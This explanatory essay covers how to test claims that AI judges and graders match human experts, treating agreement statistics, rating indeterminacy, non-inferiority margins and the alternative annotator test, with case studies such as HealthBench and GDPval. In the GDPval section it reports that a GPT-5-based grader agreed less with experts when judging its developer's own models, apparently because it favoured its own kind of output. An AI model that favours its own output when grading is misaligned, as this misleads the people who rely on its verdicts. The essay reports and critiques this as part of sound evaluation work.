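The experts and the crowdworkers seem to have measured different things. Sixteen systems each summarized the same 100 articles. The system that wrote a summary explained 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1 percent in the crowd's, no more than expected by chance. The article being summarized explained 11 to 16 percent of the variation in the crowd's ratings, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. The crowdworkers apparently reacted to something that all the summaries of an article shared. However reliable their ratings are, they don't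 help identify which system writes the best summaries.

None of this proves that the experts were right. The crowdworkers rated once, on their own, while the experts rated twice and saw one another's scores before the second round. The experts' alpha was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. Someone who picked the panel with the higher agreement would have chosen the crowd after one round and the experts after two.

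Narayanan's result comes from one dataset, one prompt template and one family of models. Of the 13 collections Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed this comparison for individual items, mostly because two separate panels rated the same items in so few of them. But the result has a precedent in machine translation, where Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently.

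### Does seniority bring accuracy?

If you hire more senior experts, they might agree because they are right or because they all belong to the same school of thought. To find out which, you need an answer that doesn't come from the panel.

Brand, Mokhtari and colleagues (2026), in *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, had such answers for 20 photographs of nail disorders, because microscopy, fungal culture or tissue analysis had confirmed each diagnosis. Seventeen dermatologists and four AI models each gave a first diagnosis and up to three alternatives. The team measured agreement with Gwet's AC1:

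| | First diagnosis correct | First or alternative correct | AC1 (first or alternative) | AC1 if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 residents | 58% | 68% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 6 board-certified dermatologists | 71% | 79% | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 5 nail specialists | 85% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 AI models | 25% | 35% | 0.66 | 0.17 |

In this study, more senior doctors were more accurate and also agreed more. But the study counted two doctors as agreeing whenever both were right or both were wrong, so two residents who misdiagnosed the same tumor as two different diseases would count as agreeing. By this definition, any group that is almost always right must have high agreement.

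The last column uses the AC1 formula to calculate how much the members of each group would agree if they kept the same accuracy but made their mistakes independently of one another. For the specialists, the result is 0.92, exactly the agreement observed. Their accuracy is therefore enough to explain the figure, though they may also interpret the visible features in very similar ways, as Brand and colleagues suggest.

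The AI models show that raters can agree and still be wrong. Their AC1 of 0.66 was the same as that of all 17 dermatologists, but the dermatologists were right 80 percent of the time and the models 35 percent. Without the laboratory results, nobody could have told from the agreement scores which group to trust. Brand and colleagues suspect that similar training data led the models to similar mistakes.

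The study is small, and the interval for the residents' AC1 runs from 0.29 to 0.84. The photographs came from textbooks and case reports, and the nail specialists may have seen some of them before. The models (GPT-4o, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are now old. The team also slightly distorted the images to keep the models from recognizing published ones, which may have hurt the models' performance more than the doctors'.

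No laboratory test can confirm a judgment such as whether a flaw is serious, so the best available check is whether specialists agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with relevant doctorates to code 20 texts for each of two of their text-coding tasks. The specialists agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on the texts that divided AI models least and 60 percent of the time on those that divided them most. The three doctoral students who coded texts for the main study agreed with one another at the same rates.

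On the difficult texts, the specialists agreed with the students 56 percent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another. This gives little evidence that the specialists share a school of thought, or that expertise settles the difficult cases. Both conclusions are uncertain because they rest on five specialists and 40 texts.

### Disagreement about the same texts

Across the 14 tasks in the main study by Nakamura and colleagues, agreement among the three students (alpha) ranged from 0.87 for spotting attacks on opponents in campaign messages to −0.02 for spotting emotive language in parliament. For example, the students disagreed about a politician's warm praise for a colleague who had campaigned for her local hospital. They had no rule on whether ordinary parliamentary courtesy counts as emotive.

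The language models tended to disagree with the students on the same texts that divided the students. To test this, the team set aside one student at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed:

| | Other two students agree | Other two students disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Models match the third student (seven tasks with higher agreement) | 89% | 66% |
| Models match the third student (seven tasks with lower agreement) | 81% | 65% |

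The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts where the students disagreed. Two models picked at random gave different labels about 8 percent of the time when all three students agreed, and about 25 percent of the time when the students split. Small changes to the prompt also changed the labels more often on the disputed texts for six of the seven models tested this way.

Random slips alone can't easily explain this pattern, so some texts must be harder than others. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the difficulty to ambiguity in the texts or the rules, but a text can also be hard because it has a right answer that many readers miss. Of the six text features they examined, only length clearly predicted disagreement among the students, and people also make more careless mistakes with long texts.

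The rewritten codebook is better evidence for ambiguity, because it more than doubled the students' agreement on one task. Familiarity with the texts might explain part of that gain, but agreement was also higher under the new rules among crowdworkers who had not seen the texts before. The chance that two crowdworkers disagreed about a text was 42 percent among the ten given the old rules and 29 percent among the twelve given the new ones.

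Under the new rules, several models' agreement with the students was between 0.54 and 0.64, although two of the smaller models did worse than before. The students disagreed with the original study's published labels about as rarely as they disagreed with each other, so the new rules don't seem to have raised agreement by changing what the labels measure.

Each of 165 crowdworkers labeled 20 texts for one task. Half were texts that the models agreed on, and half were texts that they disagreed on. The crowdworkers' average alpha with the students was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models, and the models' alpha was higher in 11 of the 14 tasks. Carelessness or confusion probably explains the crowdworkers' lower alpha, since they agreed with one another on only 60 percent of the easy texts in the two tasks that the specialists also coded. In SummEval, by contrast, a crowd disagreed with a small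 panel but still measured something consistently.

Taking the models' majority vote raised alpha with individual students by 0.07, almost as much as taking the students' majority did. The models' labels therefore also contain some individual variation that voting averages out. Nakamura and colleagues warn that the pooled labels aren't necessarily more accurate, because a majority can outvote a defensible reading.

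### Are humans and models "observationally equivalent"?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and recent language models are "observationally equivalent" when they code texts, and that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. Part of this is convincing. If you would accept a third student's labels because she agrees with the other two, you have a similar reason to accept the labels of a model that agrees with them just as often.

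The model and the student may still differ in accuracy. Suppose another system agrees with each of the publisher's experts on 1,490 of the 2,000 summaries, as often as the experts agree with one another. If the system is right about all 2,000, each expert is right about 1,490. But the agreement figures would be the same if the first expert were right about all 2,000 and the system about 1,490.

People and models have trouble with the same texts, which is some evidence that the models understood the task, since a model that misunderstood it would probably make mistakes on different texts. But models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up human confusions.

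Similar rates of agreement can also hide bias. A student might scatter 20 mistakes across 100 speeches, while a model makes all 20 by wrongly labelling one party's speeches as emotive. The two could agree with other coders equally often, but the model's labels would distort a comparison between the parties. Nakamura and colleagues fairly describe their comparisons as indirect evidence about quality.

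The three students who did the coding also wrote the paper. They knew the hypothesis while coding, which could have affected their judgments. They were also untrained, which probably lowered the level of agreement the models had to match. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models tested, helped draft the codebooks.

The team's best answer to these worries is a check on three further studies, using the original researchers' rules and labels. In one, the six original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 with each other, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had about 0.44 with them. In another, four coders who had coded political texts for nostalgia had an alpha of 0.56 with each other, and GPT-5.5 had 0.54 with them. Because these coders had no stake in the comparison, the main agreement result probably doesn't depend on the team having done the coding itself, although each check used only 100 texts and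 the weaker models did less well.

### When several answers are acceptable

Sometimes an expert thinks that both yes and no are reasonable answers but has to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). It arises when an item lacks context or when the instructions only partly define a term like "toxic". Most studies use forced choice, where each rater gives one label. Raters can instead be asked for a response set, which includes every label they think could reasonably apply.

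Making experts choose a single answer loses information that adding more raters can't recover. Suppose two summaries each split the experts evenly. For one, half the experts are certain that it has a serious flaw and half are certain that it doesn't. For the other, every expert finds both answers reasonable and picks one at random. The votes would look the same even with a thousand experts. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, forced choices reveal which answers raters find reasonable only if the available labels cover every case. One way to cover every case is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever yes and no are both reasonable.

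This could change what the publisher's 74.5 percent means. Suppose half its summaries are toss-ups, where every expert would accept either answer. The experts would then fully agree on which answers are acceptable, and would match only 74.5 percent of the time because the publisher made them choose one. A system could give an acceptable answer for every summary and still score 74.5 percent.

Forced choice can also make an evaluator pick the wrong AI judge. If people who are unsure how to label a comment tend to choose "not toxic," while an equally unsure model tends to choose "toxic," the two will seem to disagree even though their judgments of the comment are the same. In the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 percent worse than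 those selected by comparing response sets.

One of the most dramatic examples depends heavily on an assumption. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxic comments according to response sets, but second worst according to forced choices. The comments came from a collection that contains only forced choices, so the team had to assume how often raters who hadn't called a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. In an early analysis with five models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge if the team assumed a share of 20 percent or less, and Mistral Small was the best if it assumed 30 or 40 percent. Evaluators who want response sets should therefore ask raters for them.

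### Is disagreement information?

Barbara Plank, who studies language processing, argued in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that disagreement among annotators is often useful information rather than noise. On this view, researchers should keep everyone's labels and use the variation when they train and test systems, instead of reducing the labels to a single answer.

Nakamura and colleagues offer one way to do this when the goal is to estimate how common something is. You count every ambiguous text as a no to get the lowest share, then as a yes to get the highest. The publisher's experts unanimously flagged 617 summaries and split on 765. If the publisher treats every split as ambiguous, the share of summaries with a serious flaw is between 31 and 69 percent (617 to 1,382 out of 2,000). The majority vote gives 50 percent but doesn't show how much that figure depends on disputed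 cases.

A range that wide isn't much use, as Nakamura and colleagues concede for cases where ambiguity is widespread. It would also be far too wide if the experts had simply made mistakes, because an error caused by tiredness isn't a perspective worth preserving. The team therefore recommends judging directly whether a text has another defensible label, rather than assuming that every split vote means it does.

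A more practical objection is that decisions need one answer. A moderator, for example, has to remove a comment or leave it up. Guerdan and colleagues would leave that decision to whoever uses the ratings rather than to the experts. The moderator might decide to remove any comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, even if most raters would call it harmless when they had to choose.

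The right decision can differ from the one the majority label suggests. Suppose 40 percent of experts would say that a summary has a serious flaw, and a publisher treats that as a 40 percent chance that it does. Rechecking the summary costs $20, and printing a seriously flawed one costs $100. Printing it unchecked would cost $40 on average, so the publisher should recheck it, even though most experts would call it sound.

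## How should a claim of human-level performance be tested?

To claim that its system judges summaries as well as a senior expert, the publisher should give an expert the same test as the system. It should hire a fourth expert to judge the same 2,000 summaries without seeing anyone else's answers, then score both her and the system against the majority vote of the first three experts, using the same metric.

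The difference between the two scores should be reported with an interval. If experts disagree because they make mistakes, the fourth expert should match the majority on about 81 percent of summaries, and the system should trail her by about 6 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 9. If instead half the summaries are toss-ups, the gap should be about zero, give or take 2 points.

Many studies compare human and AI results using figures that aren't comparable. *SteuerLLM* (2026), which presents a language model for German tax law, had three people with a tax law background grade 20 statements. Their reliability was only 0.367 on an intraclass correlation, which measures how closely individual graders' scores agree. The paper contrasts this with the scores of an automated grader, which had a rank correlation of 0.718 with the average human score on 59 statements. The two figures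 use different statistics and different numbers of statements, and only the second measures agreement with an average rather than between individuals, so they can't show whether the automated grader is better than a person.

A single held-out expert may also not be typical of other experts. If the scores of equally qualified experts have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of three held-out experts has a standard error of 4/√3, or 2.3 points, however many summaries they judge. A claim about experts in general therefore needs several held-out experts, and preferably more than one panel to supply the labels. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two separate groups of physicians answered the same 82,500 questions about whether AI responses met certain criteria. An automated judge had a macro F1 of 0.844 against one group's labels and 0.808 against the other's.

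### No difference, or not enough data?

Suppose the publisher tests only 100 summaries and its system trails the fourth expert by 2 points. If the two give different answers on 30 percent of the summaries, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13 points behind to 9 points ahead. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the system could still be much worse than the expert.

To show that the system is good enough, the publisher has to decide beforehand how large a shortfall it would accept, say 5 points. The system is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −5, and equivalent if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. Most buyers only care about non-inferiority, since few would object to higher accuracy.

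With 2,000 summaries, the interval extends about 2.4 points either way. A system that trailed the expert by 2 points would have an interval of −4.4 to +0.4 and would count as non-inferior. One that trailed by 2.5 points would have an interval of −4.9 to −0.1, so it would be both significantly worse than the expert and non-inferior. Both results can hold because the publisher has said it can accept a deficit of that size.

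The number of summaries needed to detect a gap is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *disagreement* / *gap*²

The 1.96 comes from the 95 percent interval, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. *Disagreement* is the share of summaries on which the system and the expert give different answers. Only these summaries affect the difference between their scores, because identical answers either both match the label or both miss it.

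If experts slip, the system and the fourth expert should disagree on about 30 percent of summaries. Detecting a 5-point gap then takes 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.05², or about 940 summaries. If half the summaries are toss-ups, disagreement is 25.5 percent and about 800 summaries are needed. Showing non-inferiority within 5 points takes the same number if the system and the expert are in fact equally good. A 2-point gap would take almost 5,900 summaries, so the publisher's 2,000 are enough for a 5-point gap but not a 2-point one.

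Some studies treat a lack of evidence for a difference as a pass. Zhao and colleagues decided that their clinical grader would be acceptable if its F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95 percent interval included their average. Under the second condition, a weak grader is more likely to pass if the researchers test it on fewer items, because the interval is wider. (It made no difference in the end, since the grader scored above the physicians' average.)

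Small samples can also make a system look better than people. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time about which of two research reports was better, while the experts agreed with one another 58 percent of the time. The paper suggests that the judge may follow the expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does. But the test used only 10 pairs of reports, and the interval for the judge runs from 54 to 80 percent, so the judge could actually agree with experts slightly less often than they agree with one another.

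### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace a human annotator when nobody has an answer key. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labeled. For the publisher, it would work like this:

1. Leave out one expert. For each summary, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same answer as the system, and the share who gave the same answer as the left-out expert.
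2. Whichever of the two has the higher share wins that summary, and equal shares are a tie. The expert's advantage is the share of summaries that she wins minus the share that the system wins.
3. Choose a margin, ε, to reflect the fact that the system is cheaper than an expert. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the expert's advantage is reliably smaller than ε.
4. Repeat this for each expert. Because several tests produce more false positives than one, apply a correction (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure) that keeps the expected share of false positives among the system's victories to 5 percent.
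5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of experts against whom the system passed. If it is at least one half, the system can replace an annotator.

The t-test uses this statistic, where *s* is the standard deviation of the results for individual summaries (1 if the expert wins, −1 if the system wins and 0 for a tie):

*t* = (*advantage* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*)

The test is a form of non-inferiority test, so its result depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They based these values partly on results from their ten datasets, where nearly every model passed with a margin above 0.3 and nearly all failed with one below 0.05. They accept other values if researchers can justify them, for example by the consequences of mistakes.

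A margin of 0.2 is generous enough to pass a system that makes almost 50 percent more mistakes than an expert. Suppose the publisher's experts sometimes make mistakes, and it leaves out the first one. When the other two disagree, the system and the first expert each match exactly one of them, so neither wins the summary. The first expert would win about 277 summaries and the system about 177, an advantage of 100 out of 2,000, or 0.05. The system would easily pass against all three experts, and it would usually pass with only 100 summaries.

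Passing therefore justifies using the system in place of one more annotator from the same pool, on the same kind of item, if you accept the margin. It doesn't show that the system is as accurate as an expert. Calderon and colleagues say that researchers who want to show that a model outperforms people should set ε to 0 and use real gold labels. They also prove that a system gets the best possible result by always giving the annotators' majority answer, so copying the majority's mistakes helps it pass.

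### Does disagreement make the test harder or easier?

Calderon and colleagues say that a model is unlikely to pass when annotators disagree widely, because it is then hard to tell whether the model or a given annotator is closer to the rest. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* says instead that the test gets easier to pass as a panel disagrees more.

With a margin of 0.2 and yes-or-no questions, the second view is right. Consider a system that tosses a coin, and let *A* be the rate at which two of three experts agree. When one expert is left out, the other two agree with each other on a share *A* of the items. She matches both of them on the unanimous items, which on average are a share (3*A* − 1)/2 of the total, while the coin matches both on a share *A*/2. So:

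expert's average advantage over a coin = *A* − 0.5

For the publisher, the experts' advantage over the coin is 0.245, so the coin fails. If the experts agreed on less than 70 percent of summaries, their advantage would be below 0.2, and the coin would pass given enough summaries. If the experts were also tossing coins, the coin would pass almost every time with 100 summaries, because the margin of 0.2 would be four standard errors. Calderon and colleagues' view does hold when ε is 0, because a model then has to beat the experts outright, and noise makes this harder to show.

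A test can also mislead when experts give the same answer most of the time. In the SummEval collection, experts gave summaries the top score for consistency 89 percent of the time. A small open model from Mistral also gave that score nearly always, so it ranked as the best of the six judges even though its correlation with the experts across all four qualities was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight and testing each quality separately.

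The test also needs many labels from each person. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators with only 10 pairs of texts each, which made the winning rate uninformative, so it instead reports how often the model did at least as well as the left-out annotator. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the procedure to datasets without shared annotators by replacing one human label with the model's and measuring how agreement within the panel changes. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. In four cases, agreement was at least as high with the model as without it, but the judge still failed because the estimate was too uncertain. The paper also warns that passing means less when human agreement is low.

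### A search product and a survey writer

Redpine, a Swedish company, published an evaluation of its scientific search tool in October 2026. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked whether answers to medical questions stated the facts they should. A second model, Jev, judged the same answers. Three experts with PhDs also labeled a sample of the answers, without knowing whether each came from an agent with Redpine's tool or one with only web search.

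Both judges had a winning rate of 100 percent on the alternative annotator test with a margin of 0.2. They also agreed with individual experts (kappas of 0.59 and 0.55) more than the experts agreed with each other (0.48). The Redpine evaluation rightly describes this as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it."

The team had also decided in advance to call a judge adequate only if the experts themselves were reliable enough. It required an alpha of at least 0.80 on whether an answer stated a fact, and at least 0.667 when the experts also had to distinguish facts the answer contradicted from facts it left out. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49, so the team drew no conclusion about whether the judges were adequate. Without those requirements, the team might have been tempted to present the favorable kappas as a success.

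Both authors work for Redpine, and they built the questions from papers in Redpine's own collection. They deserve credit for their restraint about the judge, but their comparison of the product with web search still relies on the judge's scores. By those scores, adding Redpine's tool raised the share of required facts in the answers by 10 points (interval 6 to 14). After the team corrected the estimate using the experts' labels, the gain was 15.5 points (interval −2 to 33). The corrected estimate is still positive, but its interval includes zero, so the product may have made no difference.

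*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of an agent that writes surveys of scientific literature, tested its AI judge differently. On each of six topics, four people compared the agent's survey with one written by humans. The team then replaced one person at a time with the judge and recalculated Fleiss' kappa. It was 0.658 for the all-human panel, 0.640 with the judge, and 0.246 with a random evaluator in the person's place. The team concludes that the judge preserves consensus about as well as a human annotator.

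This method understates any difference, because a panel of four contains six pairs and replacing one person changes only three of them. The other three pairs still compare two people, so even a random evaluator leaves a kappa well above zero. Comparing pairs directly gives a bigger gap, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.646 between the judge and a person and 0.696 between two people. With six topics, either gap could be due to chance.

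The random evaluator is also too easy to beat. When asked which survey had more depth, the experts chose the agent's every time, so a judge that always preferred the agent's survey would have agreed with them perfectly on that question without reading either survey.

### HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI checked its automated graders against experts in both large benchmarks it released in 2025. On HealthBench, the GPT-4.1 grader had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas report that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. They suggest that its score is due to physicians' disagreement "mechanically capping" F1 rather than to a limitation of the model.

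The data don't establish such a cap. Physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases, but 94 percent of cases had only two physicians, so we can't tell how often a disagreement was one physician's mistake. If every disagreement was a mistake, each physician would be wrong about 13 percent of the time. Since 77 percent of the physicians' labels were "met," a perfect grader would then have a macro F1 of about 0.78 against those labels, and physicians would score about 0.68 against one another.

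*MeditronFO* (2026) later measured the physicians' score on the same 29,511 cases and got 0.672. On the same metric, Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 0.698 (interval 0.692 to 0.705). The comparison is well matched and the sample is large, but the physicians' score mostly reflects how well one physician agrees with one other. The result shows that Gemma agrees with a physician slightly more than a second physician does, without showing how close Gemma is to a perfect grader.

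Results for other graders differ. On 52 cases that *JHealthBench-L* shares with the original physician data, its graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 in English, compared with 0.728 for the physicians. The choice of grader also changes the scores of the models. On one part of HealthBench, MeditronFO's grader gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a score 6.4 points lower than the one OpenAI had published, but on two other parts it gave higher scores. Two graders can therefore both look about as good as a physician and still give the same model different scores.

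In GDPval, experts compared an AI system's work with a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues coded each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts *H* and *A*:

agreement = 1 − |*H* − *A*|

The grader agrees with experts 66 percent of the time, and experts agree with each other 71 percent of the time. Tossing a coin would produce 50 percent agreement if nobody declared a tie, so the grader's improvement over chance is about three quarters of the experts' (16 points compared with 21).

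The overall figure also hides a bias in the grader, which runs on GPT-5. It agreed less with experts when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favor their own output. The grader is therefore less reliable for comparing OpenAI's best models with professionals, which is one of the main things people want to learn from GDPval.

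*MKA* (2026) applied the same measure to a grader that checks factual requirements, such as whether a calculated value is correct. The grader agreed with people 96.2 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 99.8 percent of the time, which the paper describes as reaching 96.4 percent of the human ceiling. But the grader disagreed with people 19 times as often as people disagreed with each other (3.8 percent of verdicts versus 0.2 percent). When a task is easy enough that experts almost always agree, a high percentage of the ceiling is little evidence of human-level performance.

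### Evidence from outside the panel

All of these comparisons treat the experts' labels as the standard. The publisher could instead ask new experts to settle the cases where its system and the fourth expert disagree. On a yes-or-no question, the two are both right or both wrong whenever they agree, so rechecking those cases wouldn't help show which is more accurate.

If experts sometimes make mistakes, the system and the fourth expert should disagree on about 610 of the 2,000 summaries. The expert would be right on about 375 of these and the system on about 235, an accuracy gap of 140 summaries, or 7 percentage points. Because the reviewers will also make mistakes, the gap would appear to be about 5 points with one reviewer per summary and about 6 with the majority of three. If instead half the summaries could reasonably be judged either way, the reviewers should side with the expert and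 the system equally often.

The reviewers must not know which answer came from the system. This can be difficult to ensure with longer pieces of work. In GDPval, the work was unlabeled, but Patwardhan and colleagues admit that the experts may have recognized some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Redpine replaced the citations in its answers with placeholders and kept the two answers to each question at least two screens apart.

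Reviewers should also give their own verdict before seeing anyone else's, and only that verdict should count. It is much easier for an AI judge to give a score that people find acceptable than to give the score they would have chosen themselves. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people graded answers independently and then looked at an AI judge's grading. They found 96 percent of it acceptable or mainly acceptable, but only 40 percent of the judge's scores were within ten percentage points of their own. Pairs of people were that close 46.7 percent of the time.

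Reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the system and the expert share. To find out whether either is good enough, the publisher should also have reviewers, ideally ones who trained somewhere else, check a random sample of the summaries on which the system and the expert agree.

The other option is to wait and see which printed summaries need corrections, then check whether the system's flags or the expert's predicted them better. This comes closer to what the publisher cares about, but corrections are rare, and some serious flaws never come to light. The publisher also can't observe what would have happened to summaries it held back. To avoid the wait, it could run the system on summaries it printed years ago, provided the corrections weren't in the system's training data.

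To test the surveys by outcome rather than by raters' opinions, Yang and colleagues gave a coding agent one survey as its only reading and asked it to improve a method for solving physics equations with neural networks. The average error was 0.015 with their agent's survey, 0.065 with a human-written one, 0.129 with no survey, and 0.163 with a survey from a rival system. However, these results come from one topic and the best of three runs in each condition. The rival system's survey also appeared to be worse than no survey, which suggests that luck played a large part.

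Blind review is usually the more practical choice for a question like whether a flaw is serious. When a later outcome can settle the question, that outcome is much better evidence than another opinion.

### What a report should state

Anyone who claims that a system performs at human level should report:

- who the experts were, how many there were, and whether they worked independently
- how the researchers chose the items, how many there were, and how common each label was
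- how they turned the experts' answers into labels, including what they did with ties and which items they dropped
- the scores of the system and of each held-out expert on the same items, with the same labels and the same metric
- the difference between those scores, with an interval, and whether the interval allows for the choice of experts as well as the choice of items
- the largest shortfall they were willing to accept, why they chose it, and whether they did so before seeing the results
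- how often each pair of experts agreed, with the full table of their answers
- separate results for items on which the experts agreed and items on which they split
- how the system's mistakes differ from the experts', including how serious they are
- any evidence from blind review or later outcomes
- who built the system, who paid for the evaluation, and whether other researchers can get the individual labels
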